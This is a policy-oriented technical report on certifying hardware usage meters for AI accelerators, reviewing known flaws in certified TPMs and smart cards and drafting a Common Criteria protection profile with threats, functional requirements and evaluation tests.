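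Like a TPM, a TCM stores measurements, signs reports and protects keys. It differs mainly in using Chinese cryptographic algorithms, now called SM2, SM3 and SM4. TPM 1.2 required RSA and SHA-1, so a Chinese company could not substitute approved algorithms and still follow the international specification. TPM 2.0 allows makers to include the Chinese algorithms alongside others.

China's motives were mixed. The policy kept foreign cryptography out of sensitive systems, but it also gave the state control over encryption and created business for domestic chipmakers. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the decision came from distrust of the TPM itself. Foreign certificates did not resolve the problem, and those from Germany or France had no official standing in China, which does not belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement.

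The split has since narrowed. China's Cryptography Law, in force since 2020, exempts mass-market consumer products from import licensing. The Trusted Computing Group has a working group for Greater China. In November 2026 NIST listed a TPM, the kind of chip China had once kept out, among the products being tested for American certification under FIPS 140-3. The TPM was from NSING, the Singapore arm of the Chinese chipmaker Nations Technologies.

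The precedent is still discouraging for the usage meter. A TPM cannot stop a computer, and its owner can choose not to use it, yet China preferred a version it controlled. China would have much stronger grounds to refuse a meter that a foreign regulator could use to shut down its data centres. The TPM's history suggests a partial remedy: standardise what the meter does and how it reports, but let each country choose the cryptography and the manufacturer. But if China made its own meters, the United States would have to trust counts signed by Chinese chips.

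### What carries over to an AI chip

The open specification is the most useful feature of the TPM to copy. Any company can read it and build a TPM, and software that checks reports from one maker's TPM can check another's. If Nvidia, AMD and Huawei all built meters to a common specification, a regulator would need only one system for issuing licences and reading counts. A flaw in one company's meter would also not necessarily discredit the others.

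Certifying a small part also works well. The STMicroelectronics TPM is meant for PCs, servers and embedded systems, and it does not need a new evaluation each time Dell or Lenovo releases a computer. An accelerator company could likewise keep the same meter module through several generations of chip, although the module's link to the compute units would have to be examined again for each new design.

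The TPM profile lists hostile users among the people who might attack the chip physically, so its physical requirements are a reasonable starting point for the meter. Its rules about authority would need rewriting, however. The profile assumes that somebody will install and configure the TPM properly, and it lets the owner take control of the TPM's storage and decide who may use it. On a PC these powers are harmless, since an owner who wipes the TPM mostly loses their own keys. On an accelerator they would have to go to the regulator, like the crypto officer's role under FIPS 140-3. An accelerator would also have to stop working if its meter failed, whereas a PC can usually keep running without a working TPM.

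## Judging a certificate by how certified products have failed

Researchers have found serious flaws in certified smart cards, TPMs, payment terminals and encrypted drives, the products a usage meter would most resemble. Six cases are especially well documented.

| Year | Product | Certificate or approval | Flaw | Known extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Ingenico i3300 and Dione Xtreme PIN pads | Visa approval for both; "Common Criteria evaluated" for the Ingenico | A hidden tap could read card details and PINs | Two of the most common models in Britain |
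| 2010 | Encrypted USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim | FIPS 140-2 Level 2 | A finder could unlock the drive without the password | Several models from the three companies |
| 2013 | Taiwan's citizen cards | Common Criteria EAL4+ for the chip, FIPS 140-2 Level 2 for the card | Some cards generated predictable keys | At least 184 of about 2 million keys |
| 2017 | Infineon chips (the ROCA flaw) | Common Criteria, up to AVA_VAN.5 | Outsiders could calculate private keys from public ones | About 750,000 Estonian identity cards, plus many other cards and TPMs |
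| 2019 | An STMicroelectronics TPM (TPM-FAIL) | Common Criteria EAL4+ and FIPS 140-2 | The time taken to sign revealed the signing key | At least six certificates |
| 2024 | Infineon chips (EUCLEAK) | Common Criteria AVA_VAN.5, or AVA_VAN.4 for TPMs | Electromagnetic emissions revealed the signing key | Apparently every Infineon security chip running the company's own library |

Anyone designing a certificate for the usage meter needs to know how each flaw got past certification, because a better laboratory would have caught only some of them.

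### Flaws outside the boundary

In January 2010 SySS, a German security company, reported that anybody who found one of these USB drives could unlock it without the password. The encryption worked, but the password check was at fault because it ran on the user's computer instead of inside the drive. NIST first said that the password-checking software appeared to be to blame, rather than the module NIST had validated. Kingston recalled its drives, and SanDisk and Verbatim issued updates.

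NIST's point was reasonable, but it didn't help anyone who had bought the drive to keep files secret. The usage meter's link to the compute units could fail in the same way.

A vendor can also include much of a product in the evaluation but exclude a threat by assuming it will not occur. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a study of several thousand Common Criteria certificates, describes a network camera whose evaluation assumed that attackers could not connect a device to the local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the camera's network connection, which is the obvious way to attack it. The study cites anecdotal evidence that some vendors narrow the scope on purpose because that is easier than fixing the product.

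### One library in many chips

ROCA was a flaw in how an Infineon software library generated RSA keys. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and the key is secure only if nobody can work out those primes. Infineon's library generated primes with a hidden pattern that made the product much easier to factor. An attacker needed only the public key, not physical access to the card.

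Estonians use their identity cards to sign documents and vote online. Their government learned of the flaw only in early September 2017, shortly before local elections, although a confidential warning had gone to all EU members in June. Janovsky and colleagues reconstructed why the warning did not help. It named two smart-card products and the company that had assembled them, but that company was not Infineon. The certificates for those products refer to two Infineon chips, as do more than 100 other certificates. The certificate for Estonia's card was not among them, because the card used a different Infineon chip with the same library. In November the government suspended the affected cards until their holders had updated them.

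Seven years later, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) described another flaw in Infineon's library, this time in its code for ECDSA, a common signing method. Each ECDSA signature uses a fresh secret number, and anybody who learns that number can calculate the private key. The time Infineon's code took to process the number varied, and Roche recovered the number by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions. He demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to websites, and found the same weakness in newer Infineon chips, including a TPM.

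Evaluators missed the second flaw for 14 years, across about 80 evaluations. One of the chips involved in the ROCA case received a new certificate as late as 2020, so they were still missing it even after that scandal.

However, the eighty evaluations were not all independent searches. Janovsky and colleagues point out that the same laboratory usually re-evaluates a product, partly because the evidence is confidential, and that recertification reuses earlier results. A long list of certificates may therefore mean that only a few people examined the code.

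A flaw in one product may not affect another that uses the same chip. Some German identity cards contain Infineon chips, but heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports that the cards were not vulnerable. To find out which products a flaw affects, a regulator would need to know which library each product contains and how the product uses it. If several accelerator companies bought the same certified key store for their usage meters, a mistake in it could compromise all the meters.

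### Flaws that evaluators might have found

Laboratories cannot test for an attack that nobody has invented. That is a fairly good excuse for missing ROCA, because the researchers who found it had to develop a new way of factoring the keys.

It fits EUCLEAK less well. Roche believes he was the first to attack this particular algorithm, which other researchers had considered safe. But cryptographers had known since the 1990s that variations in timing can reveal keys, and Roche began investigating because he was surprised to see the timing vary in such a sensitive operation. An evaluator could have asked Infineon to remove the variation without knowing how to exploit it.

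In *TPM-FAIL* (2019), Daniel Moghimi and colleagues showed that the time an STMicroelectronics TPM took to sign varied slightly with the secret number it was using. This flaw is even harder to excuse, because the mathematics for turning many such small leaks into a private key had been public since about 2001. The team found a similar flaw in Intel's firmware TPM, so in this respect the separate, certified chip was no better. Their paper listed one affected certificate, but Janovsky and colleagues later found six by comparing firmware versions.

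Bernstein and colleagues (2013) examined the public keys of Taiwan's citizen cards and found that some cards had faulty random-number generators. They factored 184 keys. According to their website, SmartFacts' *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*, 103 of these shared a prime with another key, which lets anyone find the prime with a simple calculation. Forty-six of the keys contained the same prime. The faulty generators often got stuck repeating a short sequence.

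The chip had a German certificate and the card had a joint American and Canadian one, each based on a different laboratory's tests. Still, the laboratories may have had little chance of seeing the fault. Ansper (2017) gives the total as about 2 million keys, so roughly one in 11,000 was weak enough to factor. A laboratory that generated one key on each of 100 cards would have had about a 1 per cent chance of producing a key that weak.

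The researchers found the problem by comparing all the keys in a public database. A regulator could do the same with usage meters, since it would need a register of every meter's public key anyway. It could search the register for duplicates and patterns as new chips arrived.

### When the certified version is not the one in use

Certified parts can fail when another company uses them wrongly. In 2019 researchers extracted keys from the Athena IDProtect, a smart card with both Common Criteria and FIPS certificates, in an attack they called Minerva. The card used a separately certified cryptographic library from Atmel. The library's security target described two sets of functions, one secure and one fast, and the fast set had no protection against power analysis. The card's developers had probably used the fast functions by mistake. Composite evaluation is supposed to catch this kind of error.

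Updates to certified products have also caused problems. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates for products found vulnerable after certification. One update left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual so that customers would keep it switched off. Another, issued three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. Several vendors argued that a flaw was outside the certified boundary but gave their reasons only in a confidential report.

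Certification requirements could have delayed adoption of the fix for EUCLEAK. Infineon confirmed in July 2024 that it had a working patch, but when Roche published his findings in September, his company, NinjaLab, noted that the patch had apparently not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation. Until it did, a customer required to use a certified library would have had to keep the vulnerable one.

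BSI later certified three TPMs with corrected firmware, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. Fixing the problem in smart-card chips took longer. In a March 2025 talk, Roche (2025) listed nine new AVA_VAN.5 certificates, eight German and one Dutch, for chips with a vulnerable version of the library. In July, BSI (2025) certified an Infineon controller with a choice of four library versions. Roche lists three of these as vulnerable and one as fixed. Infineon's guidance, which customers have to follow, may forbid risky uses of the older versions. But a buyer who checked only the chip's name and certification level could not tell whether a particular device was safe.

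The firmware hash in the usage meter's reports would avoid some of this confusion, provided that it covered every library the meter used.

### Who chooses the laboratory

With the PIN pads, the evaluation itself seems to have gone wrong. Under Visa's rules, a device had to meet only one of four conditions: defeating its tamper detection cost more than $25,000 per device, or planting a bug to steal PINs cost more than $25,000, took more than ten hours or was detectable. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) describe buying the two models online for under $20 each and wiretapping them with cheap everyday objects, which took minutes with practice. They repeated the attack in a London shop for a BBC programme, with the owner's consent, and the terminal's sensors did not react.

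Both devices protected the banks' keys fairly well. The weak point was the connection to the customer's card, which carried the PIN unencrypted because British banks had chosen cheaper cards. Drimer and colleagues estimate that the banks saved about $1 a card on 70 million accounts. Customers often bore the losses because banks accused them of carelessness when money disappeared.

Visa did not reply. APACS, the British banks' trade association, denied that the evaluations were defective, refused to name the laboratory and left the devices in service. GCHQ, the intelligence agency that ran Britain's Common Criteria scheme, had never dealt with the Ingenico device, which a laboratory had "evaluated" using Common Criteria but no certification body had "certified". Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson explain in *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, a summary of the affair, that APACS itself had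 approved the device on the basis of a secret report.

Drimer and colleagues blamed the way vendors buy evaluations. Since the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, it will prefer one that is cheap and undemanding, so laboratories have to compete on price and leniency. A government could stop this by punishing poor work, but the researchers had found no case of an agency withdrawing a laboratory's licence. They suspected that agencies feared damaging confidence in the scheme or driving the business abroad.

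Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria developed the economic argument in a 2009 paper on certification. In 2012 Steven Murdoch, Mike Bond and Anderson traced modern schemes to American military work of the 1970s. The military was evaluating computers for its own use, so a careless evaluation would have hurt the military itself. In a commercial scheme the harm usually falls on somebody other than the organisation responsible for the evaluation, as it did on the British cardholders.

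GCHQ replied that a certification body takes a direct part in each evaluation and so prevents a race to the bottom. The Ingenico case does not refute this, because its evaluation bypassed the certification body. But the Infineon chips and the chip in Taiwan's cards did go through a certification body and still had flaws afterward.

Bad incentives are probably not the whole explanation. Independent researchers, who had no vendor to please, also missed the EUCLEAK flaw for 14 years, although they lacked the design documents that a laboratory receives. Drimer and colleagues themselves doubted that any cheap, compact PIN pad could have met the requirements. If none could, a laboratory had to either fail every product or read the rules leniently, and the company paying it would hope for leniency. An unrealistic requirement for the usage meter could have the same effect.

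### Whether higher levels mean fewer flaws

Studies of individual failures cannot show whether certification works in general, because they leave out the products that stayed secure. Janovsky and colleagues instead looked at the whole population of Common Criteria certificates. Their software downloaded the documents for 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates and matched them by vendor, product name and version to the US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known flaws. When the researchers checked 100 of the matched certificates by hand, 89 per cent of the matches were correct.

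They found known vulnerabilities in 88 of the active products and 274 of the archived ones, or about 7 per cent of the total. But the software could match only 684 certificates to any product in the database, and more than half of those had a known vulnerability. The true rate is probably between these two figures, since a product is more likely to be in the database if somebody has reported a flaw in it.

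About 41 per cent of the vulnerabilities were already public when the product was certified. Some of the products may have contained fixes, but this is unclear from the documents.

The study then tested whether products with higher assurance levels had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid. It used a rank correlation, which is 0 if there is no relationship and −1 if a higher level always goes with a lower count or severity.

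| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Coverage of the vendor's tests | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Control over the product's parts and documents | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Description of the interfaces | −0.06 | −0.24 |

The level therefore barely predicts how many flaws will be found. Products certified at higher levels tend to have less severe flaws, but the relationship is modest and may not be causal. Vendors usually seek high levels for small, specialised products, which may have fewer dangerous flaws anyway.

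These figures are also of limited use for the usage meter, because the researchers had to leave out smart cards, the products most similar to it. Smart-card companies rarely report flaws to the public database, which contained only two vulnerabilities for certified smart cards, ROCA and a flaw in the chip used in Google's Titan security key. Nobody outside the industry can tell whether the cards have so few flaws or the companies don't disclose them.

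### What certification still achieves

Researchers study certified chips unusually closely, so a count of published flaws makes these chips look worse than they are. Roche, who tests secure chips for a living, worked on EUCLEAK for two years, with long breaks. Few people would spend that long on an ordinary uncertified chip, and many such chips would take less time to break.

Certification also seems to have made some attacks harder. Roche gave up on the project once before he succeeded. His attack needs physical access to the device. He still advises people to use their YubiKeys because the keys protect well against fake websites. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) rates the severity of the flaw in the company's own security key at 4.9 out of 10.

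These ratings assume that the attacker has to steal the device, but a usage meter's owner already has it. Repeating the attack is also much easier than inventing it. Roche needed only a few minutes with the chip and about a day of computation, and his basic equipment cost around €10,000. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how another company's team reproduced the attack.

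A rough calculation with ENISA's smart-card points shows how far the chips fell short of their certificates. Finding the attack would score only 16 points even if it took experts in several fields more than four months with specialised equipment. Repeating it would add 10 if a proficient attacker could do so within a week with similar equipment. The total of 26 is in the Moderate range, below the minimum of 31 that AVA_VAN.5 requires, though a laboratory might score some factors differently. ROCA and the Taiwanese cards were worse failures, because an attacker needed no access to the card.

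Agencies can also withdraw a certificate when a product fails. France's ANSSI, for example, drops products from its catalogue if a known vulnerability has invalidated their certificates. ANSSI (2026) states in a certification report that a certified product may still contain exploitable vulnerabilities.

In practice, certificates seldom seem to be withdrawn because of a flaw. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that lasted less than a year, which suggests they were ended early, but only two of the products had a known vulnerability. Withdrawing a certificate also does not fix devices already in use. YubiKeys cannot take new firmware, so the older ones will always have the EUCLEAK flaw. A regulator would need a plan for accelerators whose meters it no longer trusted, especially if they were abroad.

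### A checklist for reading a certificate

Most of the information a reader needs is in the certification report and the security target, not on the certificate's front page. A regulator or foreign government could ask these questions about any certificate for a usage meter.

| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Is it really a certificate? | An entry on the certification body's own list. "Evaluated", "compliant" and "under test" mean less |
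| Does it cover this device? | The exact hardware, firmware and library versions, which should match what the meter reports about itself |
| What is inside the boundary? | The whole path from the compute units to the signed report, and the order to stop the chip |
| Who is the assumed attacker? | An owner with physical access and plenty of time. Any assumption that the owner cooperates is a bad sign |
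| How strong an attack did the laboratory try? | The AVA_VAN level instead of the EAL, and separate scores for finding and repeating the easiest attack |
| What did the laboratory leave out? | Parts marked "not applicable" or "not rated", such as side channels or cryptographic algorithms |
| Which parts do other products share? | The certificates and known flaws of every chip and library in the meter |
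| What conditions apply? | Instructions that the data centre would have to follow, and unfinished business. BSI's July 2025 certificate gave Infineon until February 2026 to correct minor failings from site audits |
| What has changed since? | Maintenance reports, new attacks, and the reason if a certificate ended early |
| Who did the work? | The laboratory's name, who paid it, and whether the same laboratory has examined every version |
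| What happens if the meter fails? | Who must report a flaw and how quickly, who can withdraw the certificate, and what the regulator will do about chips already in use |

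## Writing a protection profile for an AI chip governance mechanism

If every accelerator company wrote its own security target for a usage meter, each could choose a different boundary and assume a different attacker, and the certificates would be hard to compare. A protection profile would settle these choices for all the companies. Its author defines the boundary, the security problem, the objectives, the functional requirements and the assurance requirements, usually in that order.

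The profile's author could borrow a good deal from existing documents. *Part II* of Petrie and Aarne's (2025) report on guarantee processors lists 25 design goals, including accurate timekeeping, access to data about the chip's workload and control over its use. About half concern matters that do not belong in a profile, such as cost, cooling and delivery dates. Two existing profiles are the best models for wording the requirements. DSC-iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (2025) is a newer edition of the internationally agreed profile for key-storing blocks inside phones and other devices. Eurosmart's *Secure Sub-System in System-on-Chip (3S in SoC) Protection Profile* (2023) covers a protected block that sits inside a larger chip and might do the job of a SIM card, a payment chip or a TPM.

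### Drawing the boundary

| Boundary | What it includes | What the owner could still do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security module | Key store, signing code, licence checks, counter and clock | Send the counter false pulses, or cut the wire that stops the compute units | The certificate would not cover the accuracy of the count |
| Module and metering path | Also the circuits that detect work, the wires that carry the count, and the circuits that slow or stop the compute units | Use other chips that have no meter | Evaluators need design data for part of the accelerator, and must look again when that part changes |
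| Whole server | Also the host processor, network cards, management firmware, power supply and case | Hide other servers from the regulator | There is too much to examine in depth, and every server model would need a certificate |

Eurosmart's profile uses a boundary like the first one. The rest of the chip stays outside, although it supplies the protected block with power, a reset signal and sometimes a clock. Eurosmart expects the block to exchange data with the rest of the chip without depending on it for security. A vendor whose design has such a dependency must describe it and add requirements if needed. The usage meter depends on the rest of the chip for the number it signs.

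According to DSC-iTC, a security component can attest to data over which it has authority, such as the state of its own firmware. If it has no information about the data, it can attest only to their source. The meter could therefore attest only to where the count came from if the boundary enclosed only the security module.

A proposed boundary is too small if the owner could change something outside it to make the signed count wrong or keep the chip running without a licence. By this test, the boundary must include the module and metering path. It doesn't need to include the whole server, because the host processor controls what work is sent to the accelerator but cannot prevent a sound meter from counting it.

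The metering path is easiest to protect when the meter and the compute units are on the same piece of silicon. Petrie and Aarne note that signals inside a chip are much harder to modify, and that an attacker may find it easier to decouple a part added later. A profile that allowed separate meter chips would therefore need extra requirements, probably including a sealed enclosure.

Eurosmart handles this kind of variation with optional packages. Its basic profile assumes that all memory is inside the protected block, and vendors who use outside memory must add a package of further threats and requirements. The meter's profile could have one package for separate meter chips and another for enforcement, so a vendor whose mechanism only reported usage could leave enforcement out. The meter's profile would also need new text for Petrie's design, which uses thousands of tiny licence-checking blocks,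 because Eurosmart's profile treats the protected block as a single unit.

### Assets, threats and policies

The meter's assets belong to parties who distrust one another. The regulator needs protection for the count, the record of used licences, the clock, the firmware, the meter's signing key and the regulator's public key stored in the meter. The owner needs protection for confidential information about its work and for its continued use of a chip it has paid for. Listing the owner's assets in the profile would also give a foreign buyer some protection, because evaluators would have to check that those assets were protected.

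| Threat | Likely attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undercounting | Owner | Blocks every second pulse on its way to the counter |
| Key extraction | Owner | Works out the signing key from the meter's power consumption |
| Licence replay | Owner | Loads the same licence twice |
| Rollback | Owner | Copies the stored count at the start of the month and restores it at the end |
| Bypass | Owner | Disconnects the stop signal, or finds a test mode that the factory left open |
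| Transplant | Owner | Moves the meter to an idle accelerator |
| Diversion | Factory or shipping employee | Takes chips before anybody has activated their meters |
| False shutdown | Outsider or hostile government | Sends a forged order that stops a data centre |
| Surveillance | Vendor or regulator | Makes the meter report more than its maker has declared |

If the count is stored in memory outside the meter, an attacker could roll it back by restoring an older value. Encrypting and signing the count doesn't prevent this, because the older value also has a valid signature from the meter. Eurosmart calls the missing property "freshness", and its packages for external memory require the product to protect it. Eurosmart also warns that an attacker can disturb a protected block indirectly, for example through the larger chip's power management. An accelerator's owner controls its power supply,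 so they would have many opportunities to try this.

Organisational policies are rules the product must follow regardless of any particular threat. DSC-iTC's profile has none, and the basic part of Eurosmart's has one, that every device must have a unique identity. The meter would need that policy and at least two more: only the regulator may issue licences, and reports may contain only fields on a published list.

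### Removing the cooperative owner

Assumptions can weaken a profile more than anything else in it, because vendors need no defence against a threat that the profile assumes will not arise. DSC-iTC assumes that somebody can revoke a device's credentials if the device is lost or stolen. It says this implies that an attacker has only limited access and that the device owner "is not seen as an attacker". It also makes the "platform holder" responsible for preventing prolonged, unsupervised physical access. In a data centre, the platform holder is the person most likely to want that access. A meter could therefore meet every requirement in the profile and still fail against a technician who has unsupervised access to it for a weekend.

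Ordinary profiles also rely on an administrator to install updates, set the clock, report damage and avoid unnecessary resets. The meter's profile would have to assign each of these tasks to the regulator or the meter.

Eurosmart's profile is a better starting point. It assumes that the device is handled carefully until it reaches the end user and that software running on the protected block follows the guidance, but not that the end user is honest. The assumption about handling is risky for accelerators, because the company that assembles the servers may be working for the owner. The meter's maker should have to switch on all the protections before the chip leaves the last site that evaluators have inspected.

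The profile would still include the assumptions that the regulator guards the key that signs licences, keeps an accurate register of the meters' public keys, and investigates when a meter stops reporting.

The hardest assumption to remove from DSC-iTC is that the vendor supplies a root of trust "free of intentionally malicious capabilities". A regulator might accept this about a company in its own country, but a rival government would not. Deleting the assumption wouldn't help much, since no laboratory can prove that a large chip contains no hidden function. The profile's author could instead narrow it by requiring evaluators to inspect the meter's complete design and by naming the parts that readers still have to take on trust.

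### Turning objectives into functional requirements

The author next writes an objective to answer each threat and assigns it to the meter or to its environment. DSC-iTC skips this step by using an option in the 2022 rules that links threats directly to requirements. Writing out the objectives suits the meter better, because it makes it easy to spot any objective mistakenly assigned to the data centre.

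Many requirements in the Common Criteria catalogue are sentences with blanks, which the profile's author can fill in or leave to the vendor. What goes in the blank can matter more than which requirement is named. For example, FPT_PHP.3 requires a product to resist physical attacks by responding automatically, but leaves blank which attacks. The DSC-iTC profile fills in data extraction through extreme temperatures and abnormal voltage, while the Eurosmart profile fills in physical manipulation and probing, which involves touching the chip's wires with a needle. Two certificates could therefore both list FPT_PHP.3 even though only one of the products had to resist probing.

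DSC-iTC defined the requirements in the table below whose names contain "EXT", and Eurosmart defined FAU_SAS.1. The others come from the catalogue.

| Objective | Requirement | What the meter's profile should specify |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the records | FDP_DAU.1, data authentication | The count, chip identity, firmware version, time and a random number from the regulator |
| Protect the signing key | FCS_STG_EXT.1, protected storage; FPT_ITT.1, protection of internal transfers | The meter generates the key and never releases it, including through power use, timing or emissions |
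| Accept only approved firmware | FPT_MFW_EXT.3, firmware authentication; FPT_RPL.1, replay detection | Who approves updates, and a ban on reinstalling older versions |
| Reject used licences | FPT_RPL.1, replay detection | A record of used licences that survives a power cut |
| Keep time | FPT_STM_EXT.1, reliable time counting | A clock inside the boundary that runs while the chip is off |
| Resist physical attack | FPT_PHP.3, resistance to physical attack | Probing and manipulation anywhere on the metering path |
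| Start safely | FPT_INI.1, initialisation | The compute units wait until the meter has checked itself |
| Fail safely | FPT_FLS.1, failure with preservation of secure state | What the compute units do when the meter or its link fails |
| Limit the owner's powers | FMT_SMR.1, security roles | Separate roles for regulator, vendor and owner |
| Report only declared data | FDP_IFC.1, information flow control | The complete list of fields that may leave the meter |
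| Stay with one accelerator | FAU_SAS.1, which can store a unique identity | A new requirement to check that the accelerator has the matching identity |
| Stop unlicensed work | FRU_RSA, resource allocation, comes closest | A new requirement that covers the order to the compute units |
| Count all the work | None | A new requirement |

Several existing requirements would be too lenient if copied unchanged. For instance, DSC-iTC's time requirement accepts either a clock elsewhere in the same enclosure, such as a phone's, or a counter that only goes up. An accelerator's owner might be able to change the server's clock, and a counter can't measure a month if it stops whenever the power is off.

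The roles need similar care. DSC-iTC defines an owner-administrator, a manufacturer-administrator and a client application, and generally treats the two administrators as one. For the usage meter, the regulator would take over the owner-administrator's powers. The chip's owner would have roughly the powers of a client application, enough to load a licence or request a report.

Choosing the secure state after a failure requires the most care. Eurosmart requires the vendor to describe this state and explain why it is secure. If only the meter shut down, the owner could keep using the chip unmetered. Stopping the compute units immediately would be safe for the regulator but could ruin an honest customer's training run.

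A grace period would be a reasonable compromise, but the profile would have to limit the total time it allowed. If every failure allowed another 24 hours of work, an owner could cause one failure a day and never need a licence. The meter's permanent memory would have to record how much of the grace period remained, and only the regulator could renew the period.

Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough to verify past use, as long as large-scale tampering would be detected. For promises about future use, they want a tamper response that permanently disables the accelerator. The usage meter's enforcement package would therefore need stronger physical requirements than its reporting functions.

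### Writing and testing a requirement for the count

A newly defined requirement, called an extended component, follows the same style as the catalogue. Eurosmart's FAU_SAS.1 is a simple model, with a statement of purpose, a list of any other requirements it depends on, and one sentence with blanks for who can store what information in which memory. A metering requirement, here called FAU_MTR_EXT.1, would need several sentences.

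| Part | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To make the recorded count match the work done |
| Depends on | FPT_FLS.1, failure with preservation of secure state |
| FAU_MTR_EXT.1.1 | The meter shall count [unit of work] performed by [processing units] in every operating mode |
| FAU_MTR_EXT.1.2 | The meter shall record at least [percentage] of the work performed |
| FAU_MTR_EXT.1.3 | The meter shall record no more than [percentage] of the work performed, plus [allowance] for each power failure |
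| FAU_MTR_EXT.1.4 | The meter shall never reduce the count, including after a power failure |
| FAU_MTR_EXT.1.5 | If the meter cannot count a unit's work, it shall [stop the unit, or count the unit as fully used] |

In the running example, the unit of work would be a clock cycle in which the compute units are active. Requiring the mechanism to count at least 99.9 per cent of these cycles would let up to 2.6 trillion cycles of a 2.6-quadrillion-cycle licence go uncounted, or about 43 minutes at one gigahertz. Across 10,000 chips, this is equivalent to running ten chips without a meter. A regulator could probably tolerate this, since ten chips are too few to train a leading model.

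The limit on overcounting has to be separate. If the meter copied the TPM's method of assuming the worst after a power failure, one outage could add an hour to the count. An hour is 0.14 per cent of a 30-day licence, so a meter working as intended could exceed a maximum of 100.1 per cent that made no allowance for outages.

The profile should fill in these percentages itself. If it left the minimum blank, a vendor could write in 80 per cent and earn a valid certificate for a meter that missed a fifth of the work.

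A new requirement also needs instructions for testing it. The Dedicated Security Component iTC puts its instructions in a separate document that laboratories must follow, and some of them also specify what the vendor's documents have to contain. For the metering requirement, the laboratory could work through four steps:

1. Trace the path from each compute unit to the counter in the design data. List every operating mode, including test and low-power modes, and find the circuit that counts work in each.
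2. Run programs of known length on a special test sample, measure the active cycles with the laboratory's own instruments, and compare the result with the signed count. Repeat this at the limits of voltage, temperature and clock speed.
3. Cut the power thousands of times, then check the count after each restart.
4. Attack the path by removing pulses, holding a wire at a fixed voltage or disturbing the clock, and score any attack that works.

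In the second step, the laboratory must not rely on the accelerator's existing performance counters, because they might have the same error as the meter. Eurosmart already asks for functional tests across the full range of operating conditions and tests of functions that ageing might affect.

Random testing is not enough for the third step. If evaluators cut the power 3,000 times at random moments and find no error, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one random cut in 1,000 causes an error. But an owner would not choose moments at random, so evaluators should also use the design documents to find the few microseconds when the meter is saving its count, and cut the power then.

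Passing these tests would show that the meter counted cycles correctly, but not how many arithmetic operations the chip performed, because an accelerator does more operations per cycle when it uses less precise numbers. The regulator could assume the highest possible rate, which would overstate many customers' work. Or the profile could require the meter to count operations, but the boundary would then have to include more of the compute units.

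The requirement for stopping unlicensed work could be shorter. For example, without a valid licence, the meter shall slow the compute units to a stated percentage of their normal speed within a stated time. Evaluators would let a licence expire during a job and measure the speed, then repeat the test with the link cut.

### Choosing the assurance requirements

Eurosmart requires EAL4 with four additions: AVA_VAN.5 for attack testing, ATE_DPT.2 for more detailed functional testing, ALC_DVS.2 for security at development sites, and ALC_FLR.2 for handling flaws. The same package would suit the meter. Evaluators would need the source code and circuit design that come with EAL4 to trace the metering path. How strong an attack the meter should withstand is a separate question, but the additions other than AVA_VAN.5 are worth having at any strength.

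ATE_DPT.2 requires the vendor to test the individual modules that enforce security. The counter and the licence checker would each get their own tests, which could reveal a mistake in one even if the whole mechanism seemed to work correctly. ALC_FLR.2 requires the vendor to accept reports of flaws and send out corrections. The meter's profile should make clear that regulators and outside researchers can report flaws too.

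DSC-iTC's package is much lighter. Evaluators don't have to test every published weakness they find. In DSC-iTC's example, a written justification can replace the test for a weakness that takes expert skills and an electron microscope to exploit. That is sensible for a phone component, but some owners of AI chips will have both the experts and the microscope. The package also leaves out checks on how the vendor develops and manufactures the product.

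Those checks matter for the meter because leaked design details and test tools would make attacks easier. At the level Eurosmart requires, the vendor must keep reviewing whether its security measures are sufficient. Eurosmart also divides the product's life into seven phases, from software development to everyday operation. The evaluation must cover a manufacturing phase if the product's test mode can still be misused or if the factory is loading secrets that need protection. Evaluators would therefore have fewer sites to inspect if the meter generated its own key and locked itself at the first factory.

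Diversion needs its own control. Eurosmart requires the manufacturer to track the number of wafers, dies (the individual pieces of silicon cut from them) and finished chips. The manufacturer must return any that leave the line for quality checks to the same stage, store them securely or destroy them. This mainly keeps smart card samples away from attackers, but a missing accelerator die might become a working chip with no active meter. Only a few dozen dies as large as an H100's fit on a wafer, so counting every one is practical.

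The meter's profile should be stricter than Eurosmart's about integration. Eurosmart treats the company that puts the protected block into a larger chip as a user who must follow instructions. Evaluators check the instructions and the reasons for believing that the integration is correct, but they don't evaluate the development of the larger chip. A mistake in integrating the usage meter could make the count wrong, so evaluators would have to examine the finished connection in every accelerator design.

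### Which existing profile to build on

The third candidate is the Security IC profile (PP-0084), which Infineon used for its smart-card controller. Eurosmart also has a profile for protected blocks (PP-0117).

| | Dedicated Security Component | Security IC (PP-0084) | Secure subsystem (PP-0117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | One or more components inside a larger device | A separate security chip | A block inside a larger chip |
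| Attack testing | AVA_VAN.1 | AVA_VAN.5 | AVA_VAN.5 |
| Development-site checks | No | Yes | Yes |
| May a vendor add requirements? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Most useful part for the meter | Wording for signed evidence, roles, updates and time | Physical protection for a separate meter chip | Boundary, threats, optional packages and factory controls |

PP-0117 is the best base for a meter built into an accelerator. To write it, Eurosmart took everything in PP-0084 and added what a block inside a larger chip needs, including protection for outside memory. Whoever writes the meter's profile could extend PP-0117 the same way, with the metering path and the new requirements. They could also borrow wording from DSC-iTC without claiming conformance to its profile, because conformance would rule out these additions.

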